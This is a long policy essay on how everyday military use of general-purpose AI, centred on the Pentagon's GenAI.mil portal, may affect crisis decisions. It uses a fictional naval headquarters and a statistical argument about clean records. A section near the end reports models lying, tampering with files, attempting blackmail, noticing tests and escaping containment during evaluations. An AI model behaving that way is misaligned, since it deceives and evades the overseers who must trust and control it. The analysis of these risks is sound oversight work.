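# Routine military use of advanced AI in peacetime and its effect on decisions in a crisis

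## What routine military use of AI is and how far it has gone

Routine military use of AI is the everyday use of artificial intelligence in military work outside a crisis, including paperwork, logistics, intelligence, planning and exercises. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the United States developed a program in the late 1980s that scheduled the transport of people and supplies, and in 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, whose software classified possible targets in battlefield data. Each of those programs did one job, but the tools that spread through the American military in 2026 are general-purpose language models, closely related to public chatbots. A staff officer can use the same model to fill in a travel form, summarise a report or compare two plans for moving a brigade.

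Militaries already use advanced AI models every day, but nobody has yet shown how far a commander can trust one in a crisis. The question is how this daily use changes the decisions that commanders, staffs and governments make when a crisis comes.

### The terms

A crisis is a confrontation between states with high stakes, little time and a real chance of war or of a wider war. A border dispute that has simmered for ten years has high stakes but is not a crisis, because the states have time to decide what to do. Two states that are already fighting can still face a crisis over whether a third joins in.

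Highly capable AI means general-purpose models, and agents built on them, that can do many kinds of skilled staff work. An agent is a model set up to work through a task of several steps, opening files and running other software, instead of answering one question at a time.

Much of this AI reaches a headquarters as decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions while a person formally decides. The person's approval means less when an officer has to sign within six minutes with nobody to ask than when the same officer has an afternoon and two colleagues to help examine the recommendation. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not cover most of the software staff officers use, because that software is not part of a weapon system.

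Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are different things, though people tend to conflate them in everyday speech. Trust is what an officer believes or feels about the system. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the output without checking it. Trustworthiness is how well the system does a given task under given conditions. A watch officer may rely on a summary she doesn't trust because no one has written another, and a planner may trust a tool but never open it because it runs on the wrong network. A survey in which soldiers praise their AI assistant is evidence only about their attitude towards it.

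Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability at a given task warrants. If a model gets 99 out of 100 fuel calculations right, officers who stop redoing them may be well calibrated. But they have no such score to go by when they ask the model whether opposing ships are bluffing.

### From daily use to a crisis decision

The claim to test is that daily use of AI in a military headquarters changes what it decides in a crisis. Daily use would do this by changing people's experience with the system, the procedures they follow, the skills they keep up, the number of staff and the posts they fill, and what superiors, allies and rivals expect of them.

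Routine use of AI in peacetime may not affect decisions in a crisis. A year of AI-drafted memos might not change how a staff handles a collision at sea, or any change might disappear when an admiral asks for a paper chart. Routine use could also improve those decisions, since officers who have spent a year learning where a system goes wrong may do better than officers who first use it in an emergency.

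A fictional example illustrates the steps. Strait Command is a regional naval headquarters of about two hundred people, responsible for a busy strait with a reef that two states claim. In January it gets an AI assistant. Through the year the assistant drafts the morning intelligence summary, keeps the fuel and spare-parts tables, turns the commander's notes into correctly formatted orders and plays the opposing staff in two exercises. It does this work well. The officers find four errors worth correcting in the first three months and then mostly stop checking.

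By autumn the headquarters has reorganized its work around the assistant. One analyst now approves the summary at seven o'clock, when it used to take four analysts until nine, and the other three have moved to other posts. The commander has made the morning meeting earlier as a result. The incident report now has a box for the assistant's estimate of what the other side will do next. Officials at the ministry, who once waited a day for an assessment, now expect one within the hour. Across the strait, rival officers have noticed how quickly Strait Command reacts in exercises. In November the supplier replaces the assistant's model with a newer one.

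One night in December, a patrol ship from Strait Command collides with a rival coastguard cutter near the reef, and sailors are in the water. Half an hour later, three rival warships leave port. The AI assistant's summary describes the movement as consistent with an exercise. The assistant used the same wording six times earlier that year and was correct each time. The minister wants a recommendation in fifty minutes on whether to send more ships, hold, or pull back.

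The story doesn't settle whether the year of daily use helped. The assistant may be right a seventh time, and its quick, sober summary may keep a frightened commander from sending destroyers. Or one of the three analysts who left might have noticed that the warships sailed without the tugs that go along on exercises. To find out, we would have to compare the headquarters with the same headquarters on the same night without that year of use, which is never possible in reality.

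### GenAI.mil and its numbers

The best-documented real case is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives people in the US Department of Defense (rebranded the Department of War by President Trump's executive order, though only Congress can change its legal name) access to commercial AI models. The portal opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, and officials intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Joshua Marcuse, director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, counts 54 days from the order to the launch in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS.

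Staff who logged in that day saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop, a trade outlet, that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. In its account of the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that some workers had never heard of the project.

Use then climbed steeply. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of AI users in December at 80,000, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In February, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* gives the Pentagon's figure as 1.1 million. Cameron Stanley, head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the portal, told a House subcommittee in May that it had over 1.2 million users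 (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). The total was almost 1.7 million by the start of July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). In September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a weekly count instead of a total.

The weekly figure of two million users is the strongest of these, because a total of unique users includes everyone who tried the portal once in December and never came back. It suggests habitual use, but it doesn't show how much each person uses the portal. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites an official count from May of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per person since the launch. Michael's remark in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" is hard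 to reconcile with that count. At one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would enter 57 million prompts in 38 days, and the portal had been open for more than five months.

Heavy use is probably concentrated in a minority. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported about 500,000 heavy users, which would be about a quarter of that month's weekly users if the two counts cover the same people. Major Christopher Clark, a Marine Corps AI lead, told MeriTalk that "some just jump in and use it. Some don't." Estimates of the total defense population also differ. Michael spoke of 3.5 million people, while Marcuse's statement that 1.7 million users make up more than 42 percent of the defense population implies about 4 million.

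Counts of agents are even less precise. Stanley reported over 60,000 in May, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, attributes to him a figure of more than 100,000 by July. Yet a notice from CDAO (2026) about a change that took effect on 26 June refers to "hundreds of thousands" in the first six months. Such totals count an agent that was built and then forgotten the same as one that a logistics cell uses every day. Stanley also testified that more than 30,000 people had received training, or roughly one for every forty users.

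The missing numbers matter more for the causal chain than the published ones. We can't tell from a user count which tasks people hand over, how often they check the result, how many errors they catch, or whether anyone still does the task by hand. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that outside experts have asked for more openness, and that by late November they were pressing the Pentagon to publish at least as much as it used to. The CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that its programs carried on unchanged. "Super intelligence" is now the American government's official term for what the law still calls artificial intelligence. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) explains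 that the term covers the same technologies and implies no new level of ability.

### Paperwork and operations

Most of the documented use is office work. BGR's early account describes people writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, though some of them doubted the tool could do much more. Google Cloud, which sells the product, suggests agents for meeting read-aheads and action items. By June, officials were happy to tell an audience that they used the portal for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

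On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to GenAI.mil. Anthropic's Claude, once on the same list, stayed off after a dispute over contract limits. Vincent reported in August that officials described the ChatGPT version as a tool for document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Both models are cleared for sensitive unclassified data and nothing higher. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) had listed both products as available in May, so announced dates may be unreliable.

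One reassuring interpretation is that the agents do paperwork, while the decisions that could start a war happen on other networks. Christina Dance, an industry adviser at the software company Workday, took this view in July, telling MeriTalk that the Pentagon was not placing agents "at the pointy end of the spear".

That probably describes where most prompts went in the first half of 2026, but it was already out of date about where the effort was heading. In May the CDAO had set up the task force in Collins's headline, a 180-day pilot that places technical experts inside operational units to build AI into live missions and support battlefield decisions. One of its two leaders, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said in November that an agent his team built in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber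 Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A second agent cut a spot report for the World Cup security team from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builder's own figures, and they measure time, not accuracy.

Army Cyber Command has gone further. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that it was building a workforce of agents to run, defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A human still checks all of the work, but his staff decide daily and weekly which tasks the agents may do alone, and they add tasks as the agents perform well. The command's stated reason for giving agents more freedom is their everyday performance, so the first step of the causal chain is official practice there. The CDAO is also working with Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would handle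 a confrontation with China, on a project called Agent Network. The first targeting agents are due within a year.

Many military uses of AI fall between the travel form and the targeting agent. Stanley told Congress that agents on GenAI.mil were replacing static manuals, and gave real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict as one example. Such guidance is a reference service on an ordinary day, but in Strait Command's fifty minutes the same query is about whether a ship may open fire. On 5 October Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools for classifying and declassifying documents, to begin within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. This seemingly administrative work can matter in a crisis because a report's marking determines who can read it when time is short.

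The network boundary that now keeps GenAI.mil out of most crisis planning may not last either. ExecutiveGov reported that the department signed agreements with eight companies in May to put AI on its classified networks, and Edwards quotes Stanley on moving GenAI.mil itself to higher classification levels.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Commanders are under orders to use these tools. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It directs them to become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back".

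In the best-known sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." In AI research, alignment means the degree to which a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. If he meant it in that sense, he was telling commanders to field systems that may not do quite what anyone wants. But he did not define the word, and the surrounding sentences concern learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant something looser, such as agreement among offices. On either reading, he was telling commanders to go ahead despite known doubts.

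Hegseth directed the CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the newest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Results since then have been mixed. According to Marcuse, who works for Google, the company released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the department on the same day, 19 May, which he calls unprecedented. ChatGPT was agreed in February but did not arrive until the end of August. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* quotes the announcement's promise to make such models "the standard for daily operations". These cases suggest that a vendor already inside the system can update in a day, while a new one may need half a year.

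Fast updates bring better models, but what a staff learned about a tool in spring may no longer apply after an update. To reflect this, the scenario has Strait Command's supplier change the model a month before the collision.

Other orders in the memorandum bear directly on the links between daily use and crisis decisions:

- Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" go to the Pentagon's cost-assessment director for a review of their funding. This is a review and not an automatic cut, and an exercise in which the AI fails halfway through might well pass. A commander who wants to rehearse entirely without it now has a budget reason not to.
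- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth names test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where officials are to clear away "blockers".
- Measures of usage and mission impact are to be the main basis for deciding which AI efforts get money in future. The user counts are therefore more than a description, because the officials who publish them also have programs that depend on them.
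- Each service chief and combatant commander must name an officer to develop AI tools and fighting methods together.

Of the seven lead projects, GenAI.mil is to reach three million people "at all classification levels", and Agent Network is to cover everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The memorandum closes by calling for existing procedures to be reinvented as if today's AI had been available when they were first written, so changing procedures is a declared aim of the policy. Commanders may not have carried all this out, but the Navy at least has made GenAI.mil its "mandated platform", a spokesperson told Vincent.

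### Other armed forces

For other countries the Belfer Center's survey has more on programs and principles than on what staff officers do all day.

China comes closest to the American pattern. In 2020 its leaders affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, as part of the plan to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. The survey describes AI moving rapidly into strategic planning, training scenarios and officer education, helped by laws that require companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. Its concrete example is a group at Xi'an Technological University that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human help. This university experiment is weak evidence of daily practice in a Chinese theatre headquarters.

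NATO shares some of the American software. The Belfer Center calls the Maven Smart System, Project Maven's successor, a flagship of the alliance's intelligence and surveillance program, and Stanley's testimony describes a digital workspace that the United States, NATO and the European Union share for organising aid to Ukraine. A change in American daily practice can therefore reach allied staffs without their governments deciding on it. NATO also adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. For the United Kingdom, the survey cites the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2022, which sets out principles for how British forces should use AI, much like those the Pentagon adopted in 2020, but does not show how much they use it.

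Israel is an exception. Its forces have used the Lavender and Gospel systems in active conflict to support targeting, by processing satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. These are specialised wartime tools rather than general assistants whose use spreads from office work to operations, so they provide limited evidence about routine use.

Almost all the evidence on scale is American, and much of it comes from officials and suppliers with a program to promote. GenAI.mil is used by one very large and unusually hurried organisation, so evidence from it cannot by itself support general claims about militaries.

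### A peacetime with a war in it

Not all of this use was in peacetime, because the United States was at war with Iran for part of 2026. Stanley testified that the Maven Smart System, which had over 50,000 users by May, helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets. Hetrick's task force builds its tools on both GenAI.mil, the office program, and Maven, the war program, so the two now share engineers and habits.

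Stanley also applied a lesson from the war to office use, writing after a description of the campaign that "the question now is not whether it works" and that what remained was to extend it to over three million users. That is a large inference from one war. Quick strikes against an enemy already under attack test speed and coordination, whereas the officers at Strait Command have to judge whether there is an enemy yet.

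Hegseth had blurred the distinction between routine and crisis use before the bombing started, by telling officials in a January memorandum to weigh risks "as if we were at war". That instruction applies to a payroll clerk's chatbot as well as a targeting tool. It is therefore easier to separate routine from crisis use by headquarters than by date. In the spring of 2026, a staff officer in Hawaii drafting a supply plan with an AI model was using it routinely, while colleagues at Central Command, some of them using the same software, were fighting.

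## The arguments for early use and for waiting

Most people who write about military AI agree that armed forces will end up using it and that today's models make mistakes. They disagree about when staffs should start working with it. Some want staffs to use highly capable AI now, while little is at stake, so they can learn how far to trust it. Others want evidence of its reliability first. The two camps overlap. For example, Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, yet he lists more reasons to distrust it than many of the critics do.

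### For early use

The simplest argument for early use is that mistakes do less harm in peacetime. Every new system has faults that appear only once people use it. A fault that takes an afternoon to fix in a quiet month could lead to the loss of a ship in a crisis, so a force should look for faults in the quiet months. In RUSI's *Trust in AI*, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill call for more experimentation in training and exercises so that forces are better prepared for what is coming. In his January memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth asks for quick iteration "where failure accelerates learning and improvement". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for RAND, accepts that today's small AI accidents could be a good sign, because they show that adopters are learning. He adds that how much adopters will lose while learning is still an open question.

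But a mistake in peacetime does little harm only if somebody notices it. An officer who files a wrong summary and never hears about it learns nothing, and may trust the tool slightly more afterwards. Peacetime use also doesn't show how a tool performs against an enemy. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, argues that in war opponents will target and deceive models, training data and users (Schneider, in *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea*). Routine office use may therefore never reveal the faults that matter most.

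Scharre's main argument is that people need to start working with AI before a crisis, because they ignore or misuse tools they don't understand, and a crisis leaves no time to learn them through use. In Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), he calls GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System excellent ways to build experience, because people who use AI more develop better intuitions about its limits. He also warns that soldiers won't use AI they don't trust. He gives the example of the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American military then effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion. Schneider describes a related danger, "binary trust", in which inexperienced users believe all of the machine's output or none of it.

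She also has evidence of what people do with a new tool in a desperate moment, though the tool was not AI. In one of her wargames, players were close to nuclear war and had no good options. They then received a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system and were told that its effects were uncertain. Players dismissed the uncertainty and used the weapon.

The Patriot and wargame examples support the argument for early use less well than they first seem to. American crews had fought with the Patriot in 1991, but years of familiarity did not prevent the 2003 shootdowns or the collapse of trust that followed. In the wargame, the players most likely to use the cyber weapon were those who knew least about nuclear strategy. That suggests teaching officers more about crises rather than giving them more hours with the software.

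### Adopting in haste once war begins

A force that keeps AI out of its headquarters in peacetime may still adopt it in war, when commanders want every advantage, little time is left for testing, and people use whatever tools are available. If so, abstaining in peacetime only delays adoption until the force is least able to do it well.

The best material for this argument is in *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025). Ukrainian soldiers began coordinating over WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. The apps leaked metadata and scattered the records of their conversations, but the government did not ban Telegram on state-issued devices until September 2024, more than two and a half years into the full-scale invasion. Kreps expects that units could turn to public AI services in the same way. A ban on official AI would probably encourage this, since staff officers own phones.

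However, in her account of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone, satellite and sensor data, developers changed the live system while units were fighting, and updates arrived in days. Wartime adoption can evidently go well, at least where an approved system and its engineers are already in place. Someone who favours early use could cite that condition as support.

Governments also hurry in peacetime, which weakens the argument that starting early avoids haste. India fielded Akashteer, an AI-supported air defence network, in 2024, before it had finished writing the procedures. A force that starts early under Hegseth's wartime approach to risk has only moved the rush from a crisis to peacetime. A force could also prepare without routine use, by testing models, writing procedures and training a small cadre, but finance ministries might not pay for years of that work on software that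 nobody uses.

### Rivals who do not wait

The Pentagon argues that rivals are adopting AI and that military advantage goes to whoever adopts it faster, so every month of caution weakens the US position. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump wrote that competitors had kept deploying military AI while earlier administrations slowed America down. He ordered the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael believes the department has historically under-deployed AI. Flournoy (2023), a former under secretary of defense, made a similar argument before either man took his current job, warning that the United States could lose its military superiority unless the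 Pentagon adopted responsible AI faster.

Scharre makes the argument more carefully. He writes that open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best American ones by about three months, while militaries take years to absorb a technology. America's lead in models is therefore worth little, and the contest is over which military uses AI best.

Sceptics say the case for early use repeats old arguments about military technology. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a recurring pattern in which pundits warn that America will fall behind and the defence establishment talks itself into a revolution. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, recall the "electronic battlefield" of Vietnam and the precision bombing of 1991. Makers of laser-guided weapons had claimed one bomb per target, but congressional auditors found that forces used an average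 of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. This is a good reason to doubt manufacturers' performance claims, but it doesn't show that AI will also disappoint.

Jackson's reply is stronger because he grants that AI will bring large benefits. He argues that long-term advantage depends on those benefits minus the losses from accidents and disruption, so a country that adopts AI later and manages the risks better could overtake one that rushed. His hypothetical scenarios show that this is possible, but not that it is likely. He is also writing about national competition over many years, and a navy that already faces a faster opponent may not have that long.

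### For waiting

The case for waiting starts with the way people relax after a year in which nothing goes wrong. Such a year reveals little about rare or unfamiliar events, so they become more confident than they should be. Normalisation is the process by which a practice once treated as risky becomes ordinary because nothing has gone wrong. Michael Aaron Cody, in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), calls normalisation itself the vulnerability. He worries mainly about leaks, because people who chat with an assistant every day grow careless about what they paste into it. He also argues that the absence of a catastrophic breach so far doesn't mean that none is coming.

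The arithmetic supports his argument when the record is short. Strait Command's assistant had been right about six ship movements in a row. A system that got such calls wrong one time in three would still get six in a row right about 9 percent of the time, if each call were independent. The record also included no calls made on a night when sailors were in the water.

Pfaff (2026) writes in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it, whereas a system that fails more often keeps them alert. He draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues.

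But if visible errors keep people alert, as that paradox implies, a mediocre assistant that makes silly mistakes in travel forms might teach people to be cautious. Soldiers also don't start out credulous, since a survey experiment in Brookings' *Trust but verify* found that they can be sceptical of working alongside AI. And a long record of use, with the errors counted, is evidence, and an officer would be foolish to ignore it.

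Dependence is a separate worry. An organisation that adopts a tool rearranges its people and work around it, which makes the tool hard to give up. The organisation therefore keeps relying on it regardless of later evidence, without anyone ever deciding that it deserves trust in a crisis. Pfaff warns that the skills people hand over may decay and become too difficult to regain when they need them.

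The American dispute with Anthropic shows how far suppliers fit this pattern. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the war on Iran. By mid-April, according to Scharre, Pentagon leaders had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a court had blocked the designation. The department still kept Claude off GenAI.mil, and the platform's user numbers kept rising, so a military can evidently do without one particular supplier in its office work. In his memorandum, Trump complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and prescribes more vendors, plus contract terms that stop any company from switching a system off. These measures don't help Strait Command, whose problem is the loss of three of its four analysts.

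Defenders of early use can answer that every useful tool creates dependence. Armies depend on radios and satellite navigation, and few people think they should have gone without them. The comparison works if a staff understands when the AI fails about as well as it understands when the radio fails, but the two sides disagree about whether it does.

### From formatting a report to boarding a ship

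Another argument for waiting is that trust in a tool expands gradually. Each new task looks only slightly more serious than the last, and people can cite the last one's success to justify it, so a military can go from using a tool for formatting to using it for targeting without anyone having approved the overall change.

An episode from the spring of 2026 comes close to showing this. CNN reported it, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relay the details. During the war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public material and wrongly answered that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst missed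 the error, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders had aircraft in the air and boarding teams getting ready before officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

The formatting may have mattered as much as the false answer. Formatting is about the most harmless job anyone could give an AI, but here it produced a document that looked like every other intelligence report. *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, in The Western Journal, quotes Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, as saying that the chatbot was not designed for the targeting process and probably should not have been used that way.

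The case has limits. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and Hindustan Times noted that neither the Pentagon nor the command had issued a statement. The accounts don't explain how the analyst came to rely on a chatbot, so they don't show that months of easier tasks led to that reliance. People also caught the mistake in time, though narrowly. CNN's sources blamed the mistake on a lack of common standards for catching AI errors, and better standards might fix that without delaying use. Expanding a tool's duties step by step can also be deliberate, as it is at Army Cyber Command.

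### Models that may not stay within their instructions

The last argument for waiting is that developers cannot yet show that the newest and most capable models will stay within their instructions, so a force should wait for that evidence before building its work around them. Scharre supplies much of the support for this argument. Models have lied, tampered with files and attempted blackmail in tests. Outside evaluators of Claude Opus 4.6 cut a test short because the model kept remarking that it was being tested, so they could learn little from its good behaviour. According to CNAS's summary of Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations.

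Kane and Chaudhry argue in War on the Rocks that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale the department needs. They write that Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency comes closest to a pure "trust first" position. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, he argues that before anyone fields a model, evaluators should score it statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and approve it only for that use. His standard is Directive 3000.09, which would mean applying a weapons policy to a lot of office software.

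Scharre accepts the evidence of these risks but writes that none of them is a reason to halt adoption. One defence of his position is that the risk depends on what the model can access. A model that only returns text to an officer has few ways to exceed its instructions, whereas an agent with network access has many, so the argument for waiting is much stronger for agents. Another defence is that proof of safety may never come. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems, whatever the safety devices. If so, anyone who waits for a guarantee will wait forever, though waiting for better evidence than today's is a more modest demand.

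### Early use with limits

Many people on both sides could probably accept a compromise in which a force starts using AI early, but only on tasks where errors are visible, reversible and recorded. An error is visible if someone who knows what a right answer looks like will see it, and reversible if that person can undo it before it does harm. It is recorded if an investigator can later find out what the model produced and what the staff did with it. Kreps asks for much of this record-keeping, with the time, model version and supporting evidence attached to every AI-assisted recommendation.

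Strait Command's fuel tables pass the test because a supply officer finds any wrong numbers within days and corrects them. The morning intelligence summary probably fails, though it looks just as routine, because the worst error in a summary is an omission, which readers can't detect from the summary itself. Whether a task passes can also change overnight. A late correction to the summary does no harm in March, but in December it arrives after the minister has already decided.

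Pfaff notes that when a system produces plans, predictions or assessments of enemy intent, nobody can know in advance whether they are correct. People may still disagree afterwards, since a failed plan may have been the best one available. So the tasks that satisfy the limits tend to reveal the least about the judgments a crisis requires.

### The circle of trust and use

The argument for waiting is that a force should not use a system until it has evidence that the system deserves reliance, while the argument for early use is that such evidence comes only from use. A force that accepts both can never start. If it starts anyway, it must rely on the system in order to learn whether the system deserves reliance, and its officers' growing ease with the system will feel to them like the missing evidence.

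Trump's memorandum calls for early use and testing at the same time. Agencies must offer the newest models without delay, and officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. A planned AI test range depends on funding. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as parallel processes instead of making one a condition for the other. The problem remains, because people form their habits while the testers are still writing the tests.

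The circle is looser than it looks, because a staff can run a system without acting on its output.

Tests can reveal a model's faults before anyone depends on its output. Testers can repeat them thousands of times and include jammed sensors or forged messages, which never come up in ordinary office work. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use, and testers can't be sure of an opponent's intentions, so they can't reliably check a model's judgement of them. Evaluators would also have to keep pace with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models or certify a model that is already out of date.

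Exercises involve the people who use the software. At Talisman Sabre in 2025, allied forces tried out ConductorOS, a decision-support system that combines sensor data, in live-fire, amphibious and air operations. Kreps values the fast feedback from such trials but warns that they may overstate readiness if they lack the stress and surprise of a real opponent. She suggests giving several units the same inputs and comparing what they do, which would reveal differences in how much they rely on the software that testing the software alone could not.

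Shadow operation means running the system on live material beside the human staff while nobody acts on its output. (Kreps uses "shadow" differently, for the use of unapproved tools.) At Strait Command, the four analysts would still work on the summary until nine o'clock. The assistant would write its own at seven, and that version would go into a sealed file for later comparison. This gives evidence from real work without anyone relying on the system. But the headquarters would give up the saving that made it want an assistant, and because officers don't read the file, the test can't show how they would behave if they did. Real crises are rare, so the file would hold few of them. Testers could replay old ones, but the model's training data may include history books that describe how those ended.

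A force that combined all three could begin using AI for tasks whose answers someone can check, but it would have much less evidence for the minister's question about the three warships.

### The factual claims in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether these claims are true:

- The errors an AI system makes in everyday work resemble the ones it would make in a crisis.
- Staff notice most of the everyday errors, and remember them when it counts.
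- Months of daily use bring people's reliance closer to the system's actual reliability, and do not simply increase it.
- Officers who first meet a system in a crisis handle it worse than officers who have used it for a year.
- Forces that abstain in peacetime do adopt in a rush once war begins, with worse results than forces that hurried in peacetime.
- A headquarters that has reorganised around AI can go back to working without it in the hours a crisis allows.
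- When a tool moves on to a more serious task, somebody with the authority to refuse has considered the move.
- A year or two of delay would give a rival an advantage large enough to matter in a crisis.
- That same year or two would produce evidence about the most capable models that nobody can produce today.

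## Why good performance on everyday tasks may not carry over to a crisis

Citing Strait Command's good year as a reason to trust its assistant on the night of the collision assumes that the assistant's errors in a crisis would resemble its everyday ones. Statisticians can calculate how much a trouble-free record proves when conditions stay the same. It proves less than people tend to think, and less still in a crisis, when conditions change.

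### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a system fails at a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others, like separate throws of a die. The chance that the system gets through n tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

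(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n independent uses without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive a new dye had a serious reaction, but that record is still compatible with a rate of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the old dye's rate.

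If a headquarters has used its AI assistant 3,000 times without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. For memos, one failure in a thousand is excellent. But in a crisis the staff might ask for 500 outputs in a few days, including summaries, estimates and draft orders. If the failure rate is at that upper bound, the chance of at least one failure among the 500 is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 percent. If the crisis raises the rate tenfold, to 1 percent, the chance exceeds 99 percent. The 3,000 uses don't rule out such an increase, because they all took place on ordinary days.

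The 39 percent figure is an upper bound, not a forecast. Winkler and colleagues object to using the rule of three as an estimate. They argue that it is better to be candid than conservative, and to combine the record with whatever else is known. Someone who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely would, after 3,000 uses without a failure, put the chance of a failure in the next 500 at 14 percent. For the new dye, Winkler and colleagues started from the old dye's known risk, which lowered the upper bound from 1.8 percent to 0.11 percent. They also warn that caution can backfire. A commander who deliberately assumes the worst about an assistant's false alarms may dismiss a real warning.

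Their advice is sound, but following it requires data from a similar case. The radiologists had years of data on a similar drug, while no one has a comparable record of language models in crises. Winkler and colleagues also show that when an event has never happened, starting assumptions that all look neutral give very different answers. An estimate of the assistant's reliability on the minister's question would therefore be mostly opinion.

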